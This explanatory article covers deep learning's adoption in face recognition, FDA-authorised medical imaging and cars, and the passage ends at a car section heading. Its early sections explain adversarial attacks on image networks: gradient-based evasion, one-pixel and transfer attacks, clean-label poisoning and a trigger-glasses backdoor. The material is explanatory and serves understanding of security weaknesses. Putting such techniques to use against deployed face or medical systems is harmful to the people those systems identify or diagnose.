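# Deep learning in face recognition, medical imaging and driving: how fast it spread and what its security failures mean

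## What is a deep neural network, and how can it be attacked?

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many layers of simple weighted sums, whose weights are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer's rules. Since 2012 such networks have become the usual way for computers to recognise what a picture shows. Phones use them to check faces, hospitals use software built on them to read scans, and carmakers use them to find lanes and pedestrians in camera images. Soon after 2012, researchers discovered that a person can deliberately make these networks fail, sometimes by changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. How much the attacks threaten a real product depends on the rest of the product as well as the network.

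### Layers, weights and training

To a computer, a grey picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A single unit of a network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Bae, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning*, write this as y = σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ), where xᵢ are the inputs, wᵢ are the weights and σ is the "activation function". One common choice of σ turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The units are arranged in layers, with the outputs of each layer becoming the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives one score for each possible answer. Without σ, the extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

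Training sets the weights. The program computes scores for a picture whose right answer is known, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the scores are. The program then calculates the gradient, a list of slopes showing how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many examples. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model only computes scores for new pictures.

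A convolutional network is a deep neural network for images that applies the same small filters, each a grid of weights a few pixels wide, across the whole image. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner also responds to it anywhere else in the image, so the network needs far fewer weights than if it had separate filters for each position.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

Convolutional networks were developed years before they became popular. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes three of their pioneers, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as saying that most computer vision researchers had "largely forsaken" them until a contest in 2012.

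The contest used ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Each year from 2010, entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million of these, in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored the programs on pictures they had held back. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, defines top-5 error as the share of pictures for which none of the five categories a program names matches the label. Programs may name five because a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple.

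The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* counts no deep networks among the entries in either year. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep network and got 16.4%. The runner-up got 26.2%, no better than the 2011 winner, so all of that year's progress came from one team. The figure of 15.3%, which is also cited, is for a version the team trained on extra pictures. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the design, now known as AlexNet. It has five convolutional layers and a few ordinary ones, with 60 million weights in all, and ran on graphics processors for speed.

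The vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person on the same task.

The margin alone would have drawn attention, but other fields also had a practical reason to copy the method. The losing teams of 2012 had relied on features that people designed by hand, such as summaries of local edges and colours, with a simpler classifier on top. The Toronto network learned its own features from raw colour values. Someone who wanted to recognise faces or tumours could therefore keep most of the method and train the network on different images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) credits the 2012 result with much of deep learning's later popularity, and already lists self-driving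 cars, surveillance and face unlocking on phones among the technology's uses. Any weakness in the method also carries over to every field that adopts it.

### Accidents, attacks, and the system around the model

A car's camera may miss a stop sign because of fog or because somebody has put stickers on the sign. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) make the usual distinction between safety failures like the first, where nobody meant harm, and security failures like the second, which an attacker causes.

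The model is also only one part of the deployed system, meaning the whole product in use. A face-recognition gate at an airport contains a model, but it also has a camera, perhaps a check that a live person is present, a threshold for how close a match must be, and an officer nearby. A researcher who edits an image file and feeds it straight to the model skips nearly all of these. Akhtar and Mian therefore review laboratory attacks separately from attacks under real-world conditions. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that most published attacks rely on computing gradients, a method that attackers may not use against real products. Laboratory results still establish that the model has a weakness, but it takes a separate test to find out whether an outsider can reach that weakness through the product.

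### The kinds of attack

Attacks differ in what the attacker has to touch and in what the victim loses.

| Attack | What the attacker touches | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input to a finished model | The right answer for that input |
| Poisoning | The training data: the examples, their labels or both | Accuracy, either across the board or on chosen inputs |
| Backdoor (a kind of poisoning) | The training data, and later a trigger in the input | The right answer whenever the trigger is present |
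| Model stealing | Queries: the attacker sends inputs and records the answers | The owner's exclusive hold on the model |
| Membership inference | Queries, about a record the attacker already has | The privacy of whoever supplied the record |

An attacker can create a backdoor in a model by adding examples to its training data. Suppose someone adds a few hundred photographs of different people, all wearing the same unusual pair of glasses and all labelled "Alice". The finished model may identify anyone in those glasses as Alice and still do perfectly well on ordinary test pictures, so a buyer who tests it only on ordinary pictures would not find the backdoor. The planted examples do not need wrong labels. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) lists "clean label" poisoning, in which the attacker's additions look like legitimate data.

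Membership inference can expose private information when the training data are medical. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, then showing that a given scan was in the training set reveals the patient's diagnosis. Model stealing mostly harms the owner commercially, but the thief can also use the copy to practice an evasion attack.

A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts the attacks differently, first by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's aim, such as compromising the system's availability, integrity or privacy. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) says this taxonomy is hard for practitioners to use and notes that one attack, model poisoning, appears in it under three identification numbers.

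### The discovery of adversarial examples

Researchers have studied evasion extensively, and for deep networks that work began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a picture x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r, measured by its length, that would make f(x + r) = l while keeping every pixel within its normal range. An exact search is too hard for a deep network, so they used a standard approximate method.

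"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and the method worked on every picture tested. The paper called these altered pictures adversarial examples. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich", although to a person they looked unchanged. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 steps in an ordinary image file.

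Random noise did far less damage than calculated changes. When noise made pictures of handwritten digits hardly readable, about half of the answers were still right. Calculated changes about sixteen times smaller left none right. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets among ordinary pictures, too rare to appear in a test set but spread so densely that one is always nearby. They said they did not understand how often such examples appear.

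### Why many tiny changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a different, simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like a weighted sum, in which small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels can be stored as 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A simple model could multiply each number by a weight and add the results to get a score, with a score above zero meaning "yes". In this example, each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the picture scores +1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns a score s into a probability, so a score of +1 gives a 73% probability of "yes".

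The attacker now darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, which is about five of the 256 brightness steps. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 changes together lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. The probability drops from 73% to 27%, so the answer changes.

If the attacker had tossed a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the effects on the score would have cancelled out. The typical shift would have been 0.0002 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.02, a hundredth of the shift from calculated changes. This is why random noise is a poor attack. The number of pixels matters just as much. Goodfellow and colleagues give the shift as ε·m·n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. With the same weights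 and only 100 pixels, the attacker could move the score by at most 0.02.

Unlike the one-layer logistic model above, a deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Its activation functions switch units on and off, so the effect of one pixel depends on all the others. The attacker therefore has to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The calculation is much the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method then shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a one-layer logistic model, this is the worst possible change of that size. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient changes as the image does, so later methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

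The approximation is accurate enough for attacks to work. Changing each pixel of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, altered the answer of GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner. On handwritten digits, the method made one type of deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The digit test let each pixel change by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

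Depth should help in one respect, because a deep network can in principle give steady answers around every training picture and still tell the pictures apart, which a single weighted sum cannot do. But such a network is hard to find through training, and defences remain incomplete. The theory is also unfinished. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treated the vulnerability as something to explain more than a decade after its discovery.

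### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. An attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) defines as one with complete knowledge of the model's architecture, weights and gradients. Researchers usually have this knowledge because they are attacking their own copy of the model, and so does anyone who downloads a publicly released model. An outsider attacking a commercial product usually does not, and has to mount a black-box attack, without knowledge of the model's internals.

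An attacker can query the model repeatedly and keep the changes that help. Akhtar and Mian describe one such attack that alters a single pixel. The attackers started from 400 candidate changes, varied them at random and kept the ones that did best, using only the probabilities the model returned. Across three networks, they reported an attack success rate (the share of attempts with the intended effect) of 70.97% on the images they tested. The attack requires the model to return probabilities and accept many queries, and a product may not do either.

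In the other route, a transfer attack, the attacker alters a picture to fool a substitute model and then uses it against the real one. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting 60,000 handwritten digits into halves and training networks on each. Pictures altered just enough to fool one network every time caused 26.2% errors in a network of a different shape trained on the same half, but only 5.9% in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same size caused 2.4% errors in that second network. When they enlarged the changes by roughly two-thirds, the two figures for altered pictures rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused under 3%. Transfer attacks can therefore work, but they are less effective when the attacker lacks the victim's training data and more effective when the attacker can make a more visible change.

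Goodfellow and colleagues think that altered pictures transfer because networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that causes an error in one tends to cause errors in the others. They tested this idea by giving a simple linear classifier pictures that had been altered using a deep network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This result fits the idea well, though the researchers concede that the idea does not explain every shared mistake.

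## How quickly did face recognition adopt deep learning?

Companies that make face recognition software switched to deep networks in about four years. In 2014 researchers at Facebook described a network that compared faces almost as well as people do, and by 2018 every leading entry in the US government's accuracy test used convolutional networks. Those dates apply to the software companies offered. Airports, police forces and shops buy the software later and may keep an old version for years, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how widely people use it.

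### From a face to a list of numbers

A face recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding or a template, and the software compares the lists. The ImageNet networks instead gave one score for each category. If a face recognition product worked that way, each person would be a category, and the owner would have to retrain the network for each new person.

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a face recognition system developed at Google. The software finds the face and crops the picture tightly around it. A convolutional network then converts the crop into 128 numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. To compare two faces, the software subtracts one list from the other, squares the 128 differences and adds them up. Because of the scaling, the total always falls between 0, for identical lists, and 4. A total below a chosen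 threshold counts as a match. In one set of example photographs with varied lighting and head positions, a threshold of 1.1 sorted every pair correctly.

Nobody tells the network what the 128 numbers should stand for. Training uses three photographs at a time: two of the same person (a and p) and one of somebody else (n). The network f should satisfy

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

so that the stranger is farther away by a margin of at least 0.2. Suppose two photographs of Alice are 0.5 apart and a photograph of Beth is 0.6 from the first. Alice's photographs are already the closer pair, but 0.5 + 0.2 is 0.7, which exceeds 0.6. The loss is therefore 0.1, and training adjusts the weights to draw Alice's photographs together and push Beth's away.

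Most random triplets already satisfy the rule, and the network learns nothing from them, so Schroff and colleagues looked for difficult ones in batches of about 1,800 faces. Always choosing the most similar stranger could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same output, so they chose strangers who were farther away than the matching photograph but still inside the margin.

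The trained network can compare people who were not in its training data, so a border agency can enrol a traveller by storing one more list of numbers. An evasion attack has to change where the network places the attacker's face on the sphere, moving it away from their own stored photograph to avoid recognition or close to another person's to impersonate that person.

### DeepFace and FaceNet

Before 2014, the leading programs described a face using tens of thousands of hand-designed features. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) replaced these with a nine-layer network that worked from raw colour values. They trained it to identify more than 4,000 people in four million photographs, then used the output of its second-to-last layer to describe a face.

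DeepFace was only partly a convolutional network. It first used a three-dimensional model of a head to turn every face towards the front, so that eyes and mouths appeared in about the same place. Three of its layers could then learn different filters for different parts of the face, instead of applying the same filters everywhere as a convolutional layer does.

DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. It made more than 27% fewer errors than the previous best program. FaceNet reached 99.63% the following year without the three-dimensional step. Its error rate was about a seventh of DeepFace's, but it was trained on far more data, between 100 and 200 million images of about eight million people. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the better design.

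The test was also fairly easy. Taigman and colleagues note that about 75% of the people in it were male and most of the pictures were professional photographs of celebrities. A program could do well on it and still make false matches far too often for a search through millions of people.

### Verification, search and the two kinds of error

A phone that checks its owner's face performs one-to-one verification, comparing a new picture with the face the owner enrolled. A police force that looks for a suspect among its mugshots performs a one-to-many search. In both cases the software can fail to connect two photographs of the same person (a miss) or connect photographs of different people (a false match).

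The owner of a face recognition system has to trade false matches against misses. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains this using similarity scores, which are high when two faces look alike. Raising the threshold, the score required for a match, reduces false matches but increases misses. The scores are not probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale, so a 90 from one product is not comparable to a 90 from another.

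Searching is harder than verification because every extra person in the database is another chance of a false match. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, a stranger would rarely be able to unlock someone else's phone. At the same rate, a search through 12 million strangers would produce an average of 12 false matches. To limit false matches to one search in 1,000 in a database of that size, the rate for each comparison would have to be about one in 12 billion.

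Some users do not need a strict threshold. As NIST (2019) explains, an investigator with a crime-scene photograph can ask for the 50 most similar faces and have a person examine them all. An agency checking every new driving licence for duplicates does not have enough staff to do this, so it sets a high threshold and accepts that it will miss more duplicates.

### NIST's 2018 test

NIST has run public tests of face recognition for many years, using developers' finished software on photographs the developers have never seen. NIST (2018) reported on 127 algorithms from 39 developers (NIST's documents differ slightly on this number), which made up most of the industry, using a database of 26.6 million photos. The best software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. All the top algorithms used convolutional networks.

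For the full report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) repeated the earlier test exactly, with the same database of 1.6 million people, so the improvement was not the result of an easier test. They also ran the new software on a larger set of more difficult photographs.

| People in the database | What counts as success | Best miss rate, October 2013 | Best miss rate, June 2018 |
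|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | Right person among the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| 1.6 million | Right person ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| 1.6 million | Right person above a threshold that allows false alarms in 1 of 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| 12 million, harder photographs | Same threshold rule | Not tested | 10.7% to 15.8% for three leading algorithms |

The headline figure of 0.2% applies when a person is available to check the results. With a strict threshold and 12 million people, as in the last row, the leading algorithms missed between one person in ten and one in six. The software often ranked the right person first, but with a score below the threshold.

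The test is good evidence that the industry changed its methods, although NIST could not inspect the software and, according to its 2019 report, learned about the convolutional networks from discussions with developers. The jump in accuracy supports the developers' account. Between 2010 and 2013, the most accurate supplier cut its misses by about 30%, and most others by about 10%. By 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the best algorithm of 2013. Other developers had not, and some algorithms still missed more than half the people they should have found.

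### Poor photographs, ageing and twins

Most of the 2018 photographs were mugshots taken in reasonable conditions. Grother and colleagues also used 3.2 million pictures from cheap webcams, only 240 pixels across, in which people often looked away from the camera or sat in front of bright lights. Other sets came from photojournalists, amateur photographers and surveillance video.

Convolutional networks handled bad pictures much better than older methods had. Microsoft's algorithm even recognised many of the side views left among the mostly frontal mugshots. But for at least 10% of images, which were of poor quality or taken long after the earlier photograph, the software often found the right person without scoring them clearly above strangers. A person then had to decide, and people also make mistakes at this. NIST's 2019 update lowered the share of such images to at least 5%.

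Ageing caused more errors than poor image quality in long-running criminal databases. When Grother and colleagues searched 3.1 million people using newer photographs, Microsoft's algorithm missed 0.32% after two years and 1.6% after 18 years, while RankOne's missed 2.12% and 15.4%. A buyer could therefore get very different results from two products that both used modern methods.

Better networks still confused twins. All five algorithms that Grother and colleagues tested almost always matched a person to their identical twin, and usually matched same-sex fraternal twins to each other too.

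### Results since 2018

The 2019 update covered 203 algorithms, and the lowest miss rates were close to 0.1% in a database of 12 million people. In the easiest version of the test, with 640,000 people and several photographs of each, the best algorithm left the right person out of its top 50 matches in only 58 of 154,549 searches. Some of the remaining failures involved bandaged faces or a second face printed on a T-shirt, and others came from clerical mistakes in the database.

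Later gains look small in absolute terms because so few errors were left. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* that software from the French company Idemia was correct 99.88% of the time in the 12-million-person mugshot test in February 2023. Its error rate of 0.12% was about the same as the best result in 2019, if NIST scored both the same way.

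NIST now calls the series the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and updates it continually. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a division of the same company, announced in August 2026 that its latest algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches. It also claimed that the algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs to border photographs. The announcement gives no error rates, so a 40% cut could be from 2% to 1.2% or from 0.2% to 0.12%.

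Many developers now have accurate software for one-to-one verification. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a March 2026 update of results for more than 350 algorithms. The US company Iris ID ranked 112th at comparing border photographs, yet its software missed only 1.08% of true pairs at a setting that allowed one false match in a million.

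An average can hide large differences between groups of people. In one example from NIST's 2025 explanation, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to err, but that would explain only a small part of the gap. In another example, with a different algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so the choice of algorithm matters a great deal.

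### How widely people use it

NIST's accuracy tests do not measure how many systems are installed. They test prototypes and exclude live systems such as automated border gates. They also do not measure whether a photograph or a mask could fool the camera.

Counting installations would not show how many systems used deep networks either. Taigman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that many companies already supplied face recognition for border control, at a time when most methods still used hand-designed features. According to NIST's 2019 report, software normally stays unchanged after installation until the customer upgrades it. When the 2018 results came out, Grother told users they would need to update their technology. An agency that had bought its system in 2012 and never upgraded it would have gained nothing from the improvement.

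Suppliers' figures give only a rough idea of scale. IDEMIA Public Security says that it serves 600 government, state and federal agencies, but it also sells fingerprint systems, and the figure doesn't measure how many faces those agencies check. Use is also hard to compare across airports, police forces, phone makers and banks. A traveller may pass one gate on a journey, a phone's owner may unlock it dozens of times a day, and a bank may check a customer's face only when they open an account.

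Individual cases confirm that the software was in use outside the laboratory. Grother and colleagues cite a June 2018 murder investigation in which the authorities used face recognition to identify a suspect after a shooting at a newspaper. NIST's 2025 explanation cites the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

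The number of false alarms depends on the number of searches as well as the error rate. Grother and colleagues give the example of a driving licence office that receives tens of thousands of photographs a day. If 20,000 came from people who were not already in its database, and the threshold allowed one false alarm in 1,000 searches, staff would have about 20 false alarms to examine every day.

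## How quickly did medical imaging adopt deep learning?

Medical imaging began switching to deep learning about two years after face recognition did. In 2016 and 2017, deep networks in research studies matched specialists at reading photographs of eyes and skin. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised a product that checks for an eye disease without a doctor reading the pictures. The agency authorised more than 330 AI devices in 2025, compared with about two a year before 2016. Its public records do not show how many of these devices contain a deep network, and figures on how often hospitals use them are incomplete.

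### Eyes and skin

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, affects a third of people with diabetes, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and regular screening prevents 95% of the resulting vision loss. Screening means photographing the retina and having a trained person look for signs of disease, but there are too few eye specialists to screen everyone. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues reported that a convolutional network could read these photographs about as well as specialists.

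Esteva and colleagues did the same for skin cancer in 2017. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and continued its training on about 129,000 pictures of skin, as *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* explains. The network could reuse its filters for edges, colours and textures, so it needed far fewer medical pictures than a network trained from scratch.

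*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports that Esteva and colleagues' network was right 72.1% of the time, and dermatologists 65.8%, when classifying pictures as a cancer, a harmless growth or not a growth. With nine categories, the network scored 55.4% and dermatologists 54.2%. Esteva and colleagues also compared the network with 21 dermatologists on 376 pictures and found it about as good at picking out cancers. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out that other researchers could not check any of these results, because the team released neither its training pictures nor its test pictures and did not try the network on a public test set.

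Matching clinicians is more impressive when the clinicians are experienced. The same review describes a later study in which Tschandl and colleagues compared a network with 95 people on skin pictures from several sources. The network had a sensitivity (the share of cancers it caught) of 80.5% and a specificity (the share of harmless marks it correctly identified as harmless) of 53.5%. The clinicians averaged 77.6% and 51.3%, but some had less than three years' experience and others more than ten. Given one cancer and one harmless mark, the experts would rate the cancer as more suspicious about 74% of the time, and the beginners about 66%.

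### IDx-DR, a diagnosis without a reader

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore. A member of staff with little training photographs the patient's retinas in an ordinary doctor's office, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist or can come back in 12 months. No doctor checks the pictures first.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind the authorisation in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Some of them worked for IDx, which made the product. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises the results for 900 patients: a sensitivity of 87.2%, a specificity of 90.7%, and pictures good enough to grade in 96.1% of cases. If a clinic screened 1,000 patients with gradable pictures and 200 of them had the disease, the software would, at those rates, refer 174 of the 200 and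 miss 26. It would also refer about 74 of the 800 healthy patients, so roughly three in ten referrals would be unnecessary.

The trial tested the whole product in the kind of office that would use it, with new patients and newly trained operators, whereas the skin studies had only tested models on collections of pictures. Neither included anyone trying to deceive the software. Without a second reader, nobody at the appointment would notice a wrong answer caused by a poor or doctored photograph. The manufacturer accepts legal liability for the software's readings, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

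Other companies followed with similar products. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported three trials of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

### What the other software does

Most medical imaging software leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. Detection software marks places that may need a closer look, such as a possible tumour on a slide of prostate tissue. Triage software looks for emergencies in new scans and moves them up the radiologist's queue. If it misses one, the radiologist should still find it, but later.

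To measure something in a scan, such as a tumour, a network labels every pixel as "tumour" or "not tumour". The software then adds up the tumour pixels to get a size, which a doctor can compare with last year's. Some products do only this kind of processing. The FDA added 211 devices to its list in July 2025, and the largest category, with 58 devices, was automated processing of radiology images, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

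Image reconstruction happens before a doctor sees the scan. An MRI scanner records radio signals, and a computer turns them into a picture. A network that has learned what clean scans look like can help produce a sharper picture from the same signals. One example is AIR Recon DL, from the equipment maker GE HealthCare. AuntMinnie's *GE HealthCare again tops FDA AI device list* includes the company's own list of its authorised AI products, and AIR Recon DL is on it. An error in reconstruction is harder to spot than a missed tumour, because the doctor has no other version of the picture to compare it with.

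Software that drafts the radiologist's whole report is still experimental. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) found that no device on the FDA's list as of September 2026 used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

### Thirty years of US authorisations

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised since 1995. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) analyses all 1,430 entries up to the end of 2025.

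| Period | Devices authorised | Average per year | Radiology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 2 | 35.7% |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 48 | 62.1% |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 135 | 85.5% |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 264 | 77.5% |

The total for 2025 alone was 331. The rise began around 2016, four years after the ImageNet contest and about when the eye and skin studies came out. This timing is roughly consistent with deep learning having driven the rise, but doesn't prove it.

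Radiology's share fell after 2022 because other specialties grew faster, but the number of radiology devices still rose from 347 in 2020–2022 to 614 in 2023–2025. Lee and Youn suggest several reasons for radiology's lead. Hospitals adopted a common digital format for scans in the 1980s and 1990s, so developers had large collections of computer-readable images. The tasks were also well defined, and companies that already sold scanners could add AI to them. Radiology accounted for 93% of the authorised devices from large, long-established manufacturers.

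The specialties in the list are the FDA's review panels, so radiology's share doesn't equal the share of devices that analyze images. Software for finding growths in colonoscopy video, for instance, can come under gastroenterology. Eye devices have their own panel, which accounts for only 10 of the 1,430 entries, even though eye screening produced both the early research success and the first diagnosis made without a human reading the image.

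The newest version of the list has 1,614 entries. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the consulting firm IntuitionLabs, dates that version to 4 September 2026 and its latest decision to 29 June. The list includes 181 devices from the first half of 2026. Mesko counts 1,230 of the total, or 76%, in radiology.

### The 510(k) route

Of the 1,430 devices that Lee and Youn studied, 96.2% reached the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. IntuitionLabs explains that the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer usually does not have to run a trial on patients.

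The alternatives are slower. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its manufacturer files a De Novo request, as IDx did. If the FDA grants the request, later products can use that device as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence. Lee and Youn count 37 De Novo authorisations and 17 premarket approvals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices fall in the moderate-risk class, which explains why so few need premarket approval. Devices that can connect to the internet must also meet security requirements.

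The growth was fast partly because companies can easily compare a new product with an older one, called a predicate, to gain FDA clearance. The FDA aims to decide on these 510(k) applications within 90 days of review, and on De Novo requests within 150. The predicate need not use AI. In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues cite research in which as many as a third of the predicates had no AI. A company can therefore add a network to an established type of product and gain clearance by comparing it with a version without one.

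### What the count leaves uncertain

The FDA's list covers AI in general, and according to Mesko's yearly figures, 22 of its entries date from before 2012. Loganathan and colleagues read the public summaries of 1,016 devices to find out what kind of AI the devices used. Of these summaries, 55.8% mentioned machine learning, deep learning or convolutional networks, 28.6% used only general AI terms, and 15.6% gave no detail about AI.

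The share of devices that use deep networks could be higher or lower than 55.8%. Some of the devices counted may use only older machine learning methods, while some with vague summaries may well use deep networks. Manufacturers often keep such details secret to protect their designs. In face recognition, NIST could ask developers about their methods and watch accuracy jump on a common test. The FDA publishes no such test, so the evidence for a switch to deep learning in medical products is weaker.

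The FDA warns that the list is not exhaustive. Its staff find devices by looking for AI terms in the public summaries and by checking product categories, so they can miss a device whose manufacturer describes it differently. Some of the recent growth could come from companies mentioning AI more readily. The agency also adds older devices later, so a count for the latest year is likely to be too low. In October 2023 the list had 691 entries, but IntuitionLabs calculated that the September 2026 version contains 807 devices authorised by that date in 2023.

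Lee and Youn also counted a product more than once if an updated version needed a new authorisation. GE HealthCare alone has 120 authorisations in radiology. None of these problems is large enough to explain a rise from two authorisations a year to more than 300, but they make the exact growth rate uncertain.

### From authorisation to use

Lee and Youn say that authorisation does not mean adoption. Hospitals can choose not to use an authorised product, and payment is one obstacle. According to trade reporting cited by IntuitionLabs, the FDA had listed about 950 AI devices by mid-2024, but Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, had assigned payment for only about 10. A hospital can still buy the others out of its own budget if it expects them to save time.

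*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports that IDx-DR got national reimbursement in 2021. The manufacturer says that more than 1,000 clinics have it. That would make it widely installed, though a clinic might use it to screen thousands of patients a year or hardly any.

Another company, Qure.ai, claims to have more than 250 US hospitals as customers, according to Geekweek Interia's *Ponad 250 szpitali korzysta z AI. Ma pisać opisy badań za lekarzy*. The company says that over the past year its software for patients at risk of lung disease analysed about 1.1 million scans and found some 64,000 lung nodules in scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. These figures come from the seller, but they measure how much the software is used, which the number of authorisations does not. They suggest that one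 successful product can affect more patients than dozens of authorised products that few hospitals buy.

Large screening programmes offer a better test of how the software performs on ordinary patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that Heydon and colleagues evaluated EyeArt on 30,405 consecutive screening visits in England's national programme for people with diabetes. The software caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral. That figure does not measure how many healthy people it would also have referred, and the programme would have to find appointments for them all. Testing on the spot can also help people who would otherwise never be screened. In ACCESS, a randomised trial, every young person with diabetes in the group offered the software completed the screening.

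Studies of what happens to patients afterwards are much rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Only three devices had evidence on outcomes such as deaths, illness or return visits to hospital. The search relied partly on trial links in the FDA's summaries (TechTarget, *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*), so it may have missed some trials. Even if it missed several for each one it found, most authorised devices would still have no such trial.

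## How quickly did cars adopt deep learning?

Deep learning spread much faster in driver-assistance systems than in driverless taxis. Driver-assistance cameras began to use deep networks in about 2015, and by 2023 nearly every large car brand in the United States sold models that could read traffic signs. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020 and reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, in ten American markets. Both products came decades after a small neural network steered a van in Pittsburgh in the late 1980s.

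### From the camera to the brakes

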